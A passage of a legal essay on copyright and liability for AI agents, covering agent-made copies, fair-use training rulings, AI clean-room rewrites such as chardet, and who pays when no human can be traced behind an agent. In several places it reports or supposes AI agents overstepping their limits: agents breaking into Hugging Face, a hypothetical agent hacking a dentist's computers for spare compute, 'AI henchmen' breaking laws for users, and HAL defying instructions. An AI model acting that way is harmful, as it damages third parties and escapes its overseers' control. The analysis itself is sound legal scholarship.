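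A person can infringe copyright without contributing anything creative, as a student does by photocopying a textbook. This weakens one defense a user could raise. The National Law Review points out that prompting an AI system is less like pressing the button on a photocopier than like hiring an artist, and the Copyright Office takes the same view when it denies users authorship. The florist could therefore argue that if her instruction was too vague to make her the author of the report, it was also too vague to make her the copier of the study.

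A better answer is to read "volition or causation" as a requirement of causation. Copyhype recommends this reading, which would let courts hold several people responsible for the same copy, including those who design and run an automated system. Judges could adopt it without new legislation because they created the volition rule. The Copyright Act defines an infringer only as "anyone" who violates the owner's rights. The Supreme Court has never clearly endorsed the rule, although Justice Scalia defended it in a 2014 dissent. Claimants are in a much better position than under the federal hacking statute, where Congress wrote "intentionally" into the text.

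On that reading, the florist caused the copy by sending a tool to gather material for her. That is harsh, even at $200, because she had no practical way to prevent it, while the provider could have stopped its agents from visiting well-known pirate sites. Goranin's *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* considers how a developer's precautions might affect whether it acted volitionally. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in reply to simple prompts. *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement*, in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes that courts use volition to choose between user and developer. This works when a user deliberately coaxes a system into infringing, but it doesn't help much when neither the user nor the developer wanted the copy.

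The premise that a person selects the work is therefore false when an agent copies unasked. Causation is a good substitute, and American judges are free to adopt it. *Cox* has made it more important that they do, because a provider is no longer a contributory infringer merely for knowing that its agents often fetch pirated files.

### What the training cases show about fair use

Developers themselves copy many books, articles and programs to train a model. Their main defence in the US is fair use, under which a judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Congress wrote these factors into the Copyright Act in 1976 without language models in mind, so training is a useful test of whether an old standard can decide a new question.

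Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in the same week of June 2025 on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it was, because training was so different from what books are sold for. He also held that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the plaintiffs had offered little evidence of harm. He thought that AI-written books could flood the market for human ones, and that training without permission would often be unlawful for that reason. Alsup had dismissed the same worry by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

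The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer on September 29, 2026. ROSS Intelligence had paid contractors to write about 25,000 training memos, many built around headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Her opinion holds that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them wasn't fair, because ROSS used them for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw.

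Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed that ROSS's system only returned passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes are less creative than the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that ROSS competed more directly with the copyright owner. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, states the view of a rights-holders' group. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect an expression when there are few other ways to express the idea.

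These disputes are about how to apply the test, and judges have disagreed in the same way about parody and video recorders. Fair use requires only that a judge be able to compare the new use with the original work and its market. All three courts did so, which means training strains the doctrine but doesn't break it. *Bartz* also suggests that the florist's report may be lawful even though the pirated file used to make it isn't.

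### Writing the same program again

Copyright forbids copying, so two programmers who write the same routine without seeing each other's work don't infringe. Lawyers call this independent creation. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), a rival had studied SAS's software and manuals, without access to the source code, and built a system that did the same job. The EU's Court of Justice held that copyright doesn't protect what a program does, because it doesn't cover ideas.

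A company that wants to reproduce a program's functions can use a clean room. One team studies the original and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from that description. In the 1980s Phoenix Technologies used this method to copy the functions of the software that started up IBM's personal computer, and other manufacturers could then sell compatible machines.

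In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the Second Circuit considered whether a program still infringed after it had been rewritten to remove copied code. Arney, a programmer who had left Computer Associates for Altai, had secretly reused his old employer's code in about 30% of a new Altai program. When Altai found out, it took him off the project and had eight other programmers do the rewrite, which took about six months. The court set aside the parts that efficiency or outside constraints had dictated, compared what was left, and found that the rewritten version didn't infringe. Altai still had to pay damages for the first version.

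A clean room is a way of proving that the new program contains none of the old one's expression, but the law doesn't require one. A programmer who has read the original can still write a lawful replacement if he takes only its ideas, though he will find it harder to convince a court that he did.

### The chardet dispute

Chardet is a Python library that detects which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that requires anyone who shares a modified version to do so under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for more than a decade, wanted a more permissive licence, partly so that chardet could join Python's standard library. On March 2, 2026, he released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. Anthropic's Claude had written that version under his direction.

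Pilgrim reappeared after years of silence to object, and *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes both him and Blanchard. Pilgrim argued that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code, so this was not a clean-room rewrite, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a means to an end. He had started from an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code, and the comparison tool JPlag measured at most 1.29% similarity with the previous version. Corbet notes that Claude did look at the old source, and that its training data surely included every earlier release.

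Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested how much a score like Blanchard's can prove. They gave coding agents the full source of six copyleft Python projects and asked for rewrites, with no human editing. In the first part of the study, five agents each rewrote the same project under three different prompts. All 15 rewrites passed a fixed set of behavioural tests after the agents repaired them. The initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes.

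In the second part, three agents each rewrote all six projects three times, with a prompt that asked for an entirely new structure. Of those 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% similarity and six scored below 5%, although every agent could read the original. In seven of the 18 combinations of project and agent, the three identical runs scored both above and below 25%. The researchers also wrote independent versions of each project for comparison, and neither of the two signals they tried could distinguish the agents' rewrites from these versions.

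So Blanchard's score is very weak evidence of whether the old code influenced the new. The agents' logs would be better evidence, as they were for the one time Claude opened the old source. To prove infringement, a claimant must also show that protected expression survived in the new code. A low score helps the defendant on that point, though it can miss a structure that the new code copied in different words. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, commented that nobody had identified any such material in version 7.0.0 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The lawyer Heather Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this is probably right. She considers version 7.0.0 one of the more conscientious efforts of its kind, but thinks that keeping the old name may have been a mistake. Blanchard later switched to a licence with no conditions, to avoid the question of whether anyone owns code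 that an AI system wrote.

### Can a trained model be the clean team?

Meeker suggests that AI can help with clean-room work as a neutral intermediary between the person who describes a program and the person who rewrites it. For a popular open-source library, the model is hardly neutral, because it has probably trained on the code. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) defines a clean model more strictly, as one trained without access to the work in question. By that standard, a leading commercial model can't be the clean team for chardet.

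*Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) applies the two-team method to coding models and discusses models whose developers restrict the training data by licence. Even that data may include code that should have been excluded, because people often repost code under the wrong licence. Developers of the leading models don't publish their training data, so a user can't prove that a model wasn't trained on a particular piece of code.

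Forgetting the original has never been a complete defence to copyright infringement. In 1976 a court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". A model that reproduces a memorised function puts its user in a similar position, except that the user may never have seen the original. The sensible approach is to assume that the model had access to the original and compare the programs, as the court did in *Altai*. Although a model trained on the original can't be the clean team, it can still produce a program that doesn't infringe.

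The argument that an AI agent created a program independently is much stronger when the original source code is secret. A developer outside Microsoft is unlikely to have trained a model on Word's source code, so an agent that builds a word processor from descriptions of what Word does may have had less exposure to the original code than many human teams.

### Rebuilt games and cloned office software

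Hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of old video games, for example to run them on new machines. In a matching decompilation, they rewrite the code until it compiles into exactly the program the publisher sold. That used to take years for a moderately large game. On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a site that tracked such projects, announced that it was closing because AI had "broken" the community side of the work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that people were taking unfinished human projects and having AI complete them, or racing to release barely working versions. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also reports complaints about "bad actors" who abuse open-source projects.

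Rebuilding a game can now be much faster, but it raises the same legal problem as before. Someone who rebuilds a game from the finished program until the two match has copied it, whether the work took three years or a weekend. US courts have sometimes treated taking a program apart as fair use when that was the only way to learn how to make something compatible, but those rulings don't allow anyone to publish the whole game.

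The clones of office software are harder cases. Koebler describes mostly functional AI-written versions of Adobe's creative programs and Microsoft Office, which appeared within a few days of one another, and calls this a copyright grey zone. If their makers never used the original code and drew their own icons and screens, Adobe and Microsoft have little basis for a copyright claim. Small game developers told 404 Media that people regularly clone their games in the same way. Copyright protects a game's art, characters and distinctive look but not its rules, which may be most of what makes a small puzzle game worth buying. In *Tetris Holding v. Xio* (2012), a court ruled against a clone that had copied the look of *Tetris* too closely.

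Anyone can also buy this service from Malus, a website that takes an open-source program and returns a version free of the original licence. Its creators meant it as satire, but 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* reports that it works and makes money. The title's claim about copyright is untested in court. *Can AI legally clone open source*, by the patent and trade mark firm Marks & Clerk, points out that no court has considered such a service.

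### Can a fall in cost break a rule?

The rule on independent creation does not depend on cost. A court can decide whether an agent took expression or only ideas, as it could in *Altai*, so the rule appears to be only strained. But leaving ideas free was compatible with copyright's purpose partly because a rival who took only the ideas still had to redo most of the work. Rewriting the Linux kernel, for example, would once have taken years of skilled labour, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The law professor Pamela Samuelson and the economist Suzanne Scotchmer argued in 2002 that reverse engineering usually does little harm because this work delays the rival, giving the first company time to recover its costs.

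Legislators have previously left copying lawful until it became cheap. By the early 1980s a company could photograph the layers of a rival's computer chip and reproduce the layout for a small fraction of what it had cost to design. Copyright didn't cover the layout, so in 1984 Congress created a separate ten-year right for it. Boat builders similarly found that they could make a mould directly from a competitor's finished hull. Florida banned the practice, but the Supreme Court struck the ban down in 1989 because it conflicted with federal patent law, and in 1998 Congress gave hull designs ten years of protection. These laws don't prove that lawmakers were right to object to the copying, and chip makers have hardly ever sued under the 1984 Act.

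A fall in cost can therefore break a rule by itself if the rule serves its purpose only while the conduct it allows is expensive. Whether that has happened to software depends on the program. For large products, the premise that a rival can't quickly replace the original still seems mostly true. Microsoft, for example, sells support, updates and compatibility with a billion existing documents as well as code. Meeker similarly argues that maintaining a separate version of open-source software usually costs more than obeying the licence. Cheaper agents also weaken the case for protecting the original program, as with the florist's delivery app.

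The assumption looks false for a small game whose value lies in its rules. The developer may have spent a year working out what is fun, and a competitor can now copy the result in an afternoon. Trade secrecy can't help, because every player sees the rules, and patents on game rules are hard to get. The assumption therefore breaks here, and no other legal protection takes its place, though the evidence so far is a few months of press reports rather than figures for lost sales.

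Copyleft is in a similar position for small libraries. An author can make others share their changes only if obeying the licence is easier than rewriting the code, and in Moumoula and colleagues' study the first draft of a rewrite took about as long as a coffee break. It is hard to call this an injustice, since the free-software movement relied on the same freedom to rewrite when it began in the 1980s by rewriting AT&T's Unix operating system. But if authors like Pilgrim respond by publishing less, the public loses code it used to get for free. Marks & Clerk already advise open-source publishers to limit public documentation that might help an agent write a specification, which would also make their software harder for people to use.

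## What happens when no person can be found behind an AI agent?

A court can make the florist pay for the pirated study on her server because it knows who she is and she has some money. The rules on contracts, crimes, accidents and copying all rest on the assumption that a legal person (a human or an organisation such as a company) is behind each act, and that somebody can identify, sue and collect from that person. When an object causes harm, modern law either traces responsibility to a person or treats the event as an "act of god", as Alexander, Simon and Pinard explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025).

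### Three ways to lose a defendant

Suppose an AI agent looking for spare computing power breaks into a dentist's computers and does damage that will cost $80,000 to repair. Assume that whoever started the agent was careless, and that a court would order them to pay.

The trail might end at a rented server. Somebody paid for it in cryptocurrency under a false name and installed an open-weight model that an anonymous account had published. The dentist can't find the person who rented the server.

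Or the trail might lead to a limited liability company (LLC), a common type of American company whose owners don't have to pay its debts. AI agents run the whole business, and it has $3,000 in the bank. The dentist can sue it and win, but she can't collect.

Or it might lead to a retired teacher who asked an agent months ago to find free maps for a local history website and then forgot about it. That agent created a second to do the searching, which created a third to find cheaper computing, and there is no record of what authority any of them had. The dentist has found someone with savings, but the teacher had almost nothing to do with the break-in.

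The public learned whose agents had broken into Hugging Face only when OpenAI came forward, and an anonymous hobbyist might have kept quiet. But untraceable software existed before AI agents. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers starting in 2008, and investigators have never publicly proved who wrote it.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose human founder leaves the market research, the prototype and the investor pitch to unsupervised agents. Kolt calls the example a "non-hypothetical" but doesn't name the company. A company with no human owner is still only an idea in law journals.

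Agents already create other agents, but a long chain of them with no records also seems hypothetical. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had detailed transcripts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can prove that an agent exists and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority.

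### Hit-and-run drivers, taxis and oil wells

The law has never guaranteed victims a defendant who can pay. In Britain, a pedestrian hit by an unknown driver can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers set up in 1946 and fund through a levy. Many American states require drivers to carry insurance that covers their own injuries in similar cases. These schemes work because nearly every driver has to buy insurance, which creates a pool of money, but nobody has to insure an AI agent.

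The Bureau usually won't pay for property damage alone when nobody can identify the vehicle, because anyone with a dented car could falsely blame an unknown driver. A fund for victims of untraceable agents would face that problem constantly, because most of its claims would be for lost money and data. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending money, even if nobody finds the fraudster. That scheme already covers some financial losses, but it wouldn't pay to repair the dentist's computers.

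The company with $3,000 resembles the taxi companies in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). A pedestrian run over by a New York taxi sued Carlton, who had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000 a taxi. New York's highest court held that underfunding alone didn't make Carlton personally liable, and left it to the legislature to raise the minimum.

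Abandoned agents resemble abandoned oil wells, which can leak long after the company that drilled them has gone bankrupt. States make drillers put up a bond in advance, but the bonds have often been too small to cover the cleanup, and in 2021 Congress set aside $4.7 billion for it.

So none of the dentist's problems is new in kind. But a hit-and-run needs a driver at the scene, as did each of Carlton's taxis, while one person can start thousands of agents, leave them running and never learn what they did. That makes it much easier to cause harm from behind a false name or an empty company. It also means a person can become untraceable without trying to hide.

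### Vladeck's machines without principals

In *Machines Without Principals*, the law professor David Vladeck (2014) argues that existing law can deal with a machine as long as the harm it does can be traced to an identifiable person. He illustrates the limit with HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of its crew. In his view, HAL stopped being anyone's agent when it defied its instructions, just as an employee stops acting for his employer when he abandons his work for his own purposes (a "frolic" in legal terms).

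His more ordinary example is a driverless car. Its designers told it to avoid hitting people no matter what, even if it had to steer into a wall. When a pedestrian runs into the road, the car brakes gently instead, which protects its passengers but injures her. She would struggle to prove a defect, and jurors might even think that braking gently was sensible.

Vladeck wants courts to impose strict liability in such cases. The companies that helped to build the car would share the damages, and the pedestrian wouldn't have to show which of them was at fault. He argues that the companies can spread the cost through their prices, that nobody would spend money on a hopeless search for the one at fault, and that companies innovate more readily when they can predict their liability.

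Vladeck's title suggests a harder problem than the one he solves. The car's maker is known, but the pedestrian lacks proof of fault or a defect, much like the victims of Weil's phishing agent. HAL's frolic is also a doubtful comparison, because the Restatement treats a program as its user's instrument, and an instrument can't leave its job. Vladeck concedes that accidents with no inferable defect may "prove to be the null set". Engineers couldn't identify a specific defect behind the sudden acceleration of some Toyota cars, yet an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million and Toyota moved to settle about 400 other injury claims.

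His idea of shared liability would help the dentist if several known companies were blaming one another, but not against an anonymous server.

### A company with nobody in it

Since 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that US company law already lets software run a company without any human owner. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes four steps. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner. She has it adopt an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which commits it to do whatever a particular AI system decides. She transfers the system to the company. Then she resigns, which leaves the LLC without members but still able to sign contracts, own property and go to court.

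The main objector is Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). As Bayern reports it, Scherer argues that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so an organisation stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Scherer also thinks that courts wouldn't tolerate a result so far from what legislators intended. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute lets an LLC survive for a time without members.

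How long an LLC can survive without a member is less clear. The uniform act that many states have copied dissolves it after 90 days, but Bayern points out in a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that this is only a default, which the operating agreement can change. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. Bayern seems to have the better reading of the uniform act. Whether New York's law allows an LLC to go without members forever is more doubtful, because giving it time to replace the last one doesn't obviously let it never do so. No court appears to have decided the question.

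Even if Scherer is right, a founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and resign from both. Or she could appoint 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to vote no. Only one state would need to allow this, because other states leave a company's internal affairs to the state that created it. Reyes's *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021) reports that several states have changed their laws to accommodate businesses operated entirely through code. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) accepts that Bayern's method works and raises alarm about "the survival of the human race".

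Gervais and Nay write that AI systems can lawfully operate LLCs in several states without continuous human oversight. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that a company can exist without members, because an LLC with one cooperative owner can already do whatever its software decides.

It hardly matters to the dentist who is right. An LLC without members would still be a legal person, and states generally require a company to name someone who accepts court papers for it, so she could find it more easily than an anonymous server. Her problem is that the company has only $3,000, which would be just as inadequate if it had a human owner. She could also sue the founder for carelessly releasing the agents, because an LLC shields people from the company's debts but not from liability for their own torts.

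The lack of a human owner matters more for prevention, because a human owner has an investment or a reputation to lose. As Bayern notes, regulators could still act against a company without members, and a state could try to dissolve it, but a copy of its software could carry on in another company.

### Five answers to the dentist's problem

Proposals for closing these gaps differ in which of the dentist's difficulties they address.

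| Answer | The anonymous server | The company with $3,000 | The retired teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full legal personhood | She could sue the agent, but it may own nothing | Little change, because the company is already a person | She could sue the agent, but it may own nothing |
| Limited personhood with insurance | Pays only if someone insured the agent | Pays up to the policy limit | Pays up to the policy limit |
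| Duties without rights | May prevent the break-in, but pays nothing | The same | The same |
| Registration | Helps if hosting companies reject unregistered agents | Identifies the company but doesn't fund it | Shows who was responsible for each agent |
| Liability for humans | Helps only if someone else, such as the host, must pay | The founder pays if she was careless | He pays if he was careless |

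### Making the agent a person

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper on the law of England and Wales that proposes no reforms, calls legal personality for AI a "potentially radical option". The Commission lists arguments in favour, which are that it could fill liability gaps, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and give AI systems their own reason to behave safely. The arguments against are that developers could use their systems as "liability shields" and that it would be complicated to let a system hold money that a victim could claim. The innovation argument is weak because it depends on somebody other than the developer bearing the loss, which is also how a liability shield works.

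The effects of making an AI system a legal person depend largely on the kind of person it becomes. Alexander and colleagues distinguish persons that the law creates, such as companies, from humans, whose personhood the law only recognises. Human status brings a right to life and freedom from slavery. If an AI system had those rights, nobody could sell it or perhaps even switch it off. Those would be heavy restrictions to accept in order to give the dentist someone to sue.

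Supporters of AI personhood can point to a river in New Zealand that has legal personality. But Alexander and colleagues explain that in such cases the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, not the river itself. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the possibility of a legal status for robots. A group of experts objected in an open letter, and the Law Commission reports no further steps.

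A narrower form of legal personhood would give an agent only enough status to hold insurance and be sued. Vladeck suggests that a driverless car could be its own policyholder, with its makers, suppliers and buyer sharing the cost, and a "kill switch" that disables the car if the policy lapses. Victims would benefit mainly from the insurance, which a legislature could require the agent's owner to buy, as it does with ordinary cars, without making the agent a person.

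Agents are also harder to count than cars. Someone would have to decide whether the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were 700 legal persons, two (one for each model), or one. If each copy of an agent were a separate person, a victim might win a lawsuit against one copy when a different copy had already moved the money.

Courts can already seize some property without treating it as a person. The US Supreme Court decided a case against 422 casks of wine in 1828, and in 2020 the government filed one against about 69,370 bitcoin. An agent's cryptocurrency wallet could perhaps be named as a defendant too. But these procedures mostly serve governments and people with a claim to the property itself, so they wouldn't help an ordinary accident victim much.

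### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* proposes that the law give AI agents duties but no rights. At present the law addresses all its commands to humans, even when it regulates companies or animals. Cullen O'Keefe and his coauthors think that agents able to read and reason about laws should have to obey them.

"Law-Following AI" is mainly concerned with "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and break the law whenever their users would gain by it. Such an agent may obey many laws for tactical reasons, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. The paper proposes that developers build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least those that would violate core criminal law, constitutional law or basic tort law. In high-stakes settings, above all government, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. The proposal is meant to supplement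 human liability, not replace it, and it would matter most where officials are immune from lawsuits.

This is the only one of the five answers that directly addresses how the agent behaves when no human is watching. It might also fill a gap in vicarious liability, which requires the employee to have committed a tort. If an agent had legal duties, a court could find that it had breached one and make its user pay. But the duty alone wouldn't compensate the dentist. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model could also remove its disposition to follow the law, which may be why the paper also considers ways to keep AI henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure.

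Kolt also expects agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law, as well as use it to make contracts and perhaps bring lawsuits. He argues that an instruction to follow the law would then restrain them less, because they would help decide what it says.

### Number plates for software

Cars have number plates so that a victim or a police officer can trace the owner. Blycha and colleagues propose a similar register for AI agents that ties each one to an identified legal person, with digital instruments that set out the agent's authority and let someone revoke that authority. They are promoting their own system, so their claim that a working economy needs some such architecture deserves some caution.

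A register would help most in the retired teacher's case, because a record of who authorised each new agent might show that someone else had taken control along the way. It would do little to identify people who intend to hide, just as a vehicle register does little to identify a hit-and-run driver with false plates. Blycha and colleagues list participants who operate outside the framework as one of its limits.

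Registration would therefore work only if banks, websites and hosting companies turned unregistered agents away. Hobbyists would have to identify themselves to run harmless experiments, and whoever kept the register would learn a lot about what people do with their agents. Companies may also resist registration, as Perplexity resisted labelling its assistant's visits to Amazon.

### Leaving liability with people

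Gervais and Nay reject personhood because they think agency law, electronic contracting and corporate law can already attribute an agent's conduct to "identifiable human principals". Their argument is persuasive when the principal can be identified, but it doesn't help the dentist find whoever rented the server.

Product liability law has a partial solution. The Law Commission notes that if a victim can't sue the maker of a defective product, she may be able to sue the importer or, in some cases, the supplier. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a shop that fails to tell the victim who made or supplied the product can be liable in the maker's place. A legislature could apply the same idea to hosting companies, which would have to identify the server's renter to the dentist or pay for the damage. Hosts would then check their customers' identities, which would be expensive and reduce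 privacy, and some customers would switch to hosts in countries without the rule.

Making everyone strictly liable for every agent descended from theirs would go too far. The retired teacher would owe $80,000 for having an agent search for maps. Negligence law would treat him more fairly, because he would pay only if it was careless to leave an agent running with the power to create others. The nearest person is also not always the right one to pay. In the Law Commission's example of a medical AI system, the company that prepared the data may never meet a patient but may have influenced the system more than the hospital that uses it. The teacher's case strains the premise that tracing an act leads to someone responsible for it, but courts can still decide it under existing rules.

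The Law Commission warns that liability gaps are neither inevitable nor unique to AI, and that a particular gap matters only if it defeats the purpose of liability. In 2025 it had a pending project on product liability that would consider AI, and its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) lists civil liability in the age of AI among the subjects it has examined.

By the Commission's standard, the thinly funded company is an old gap that lawmakers have chosen to tolerate. Cheap agents make that choice harder to defend, because there could be far more companies causing harm than Carlton had. Compulsory insurance would be the obvious remedy, as it is for taxis.

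The anonymous server is worse because the dentist has nobody to sue. If she has cyberattack insurance, it may pay for her repairs. But careful dentists would then bear the cost through their premiums, while the person who set the agent loose would pay nothing and have no reason to be more careful next time. The assumption that someone can be found to sue therefore breaks where the law aims to deter carelessness, and nothing replaces it.
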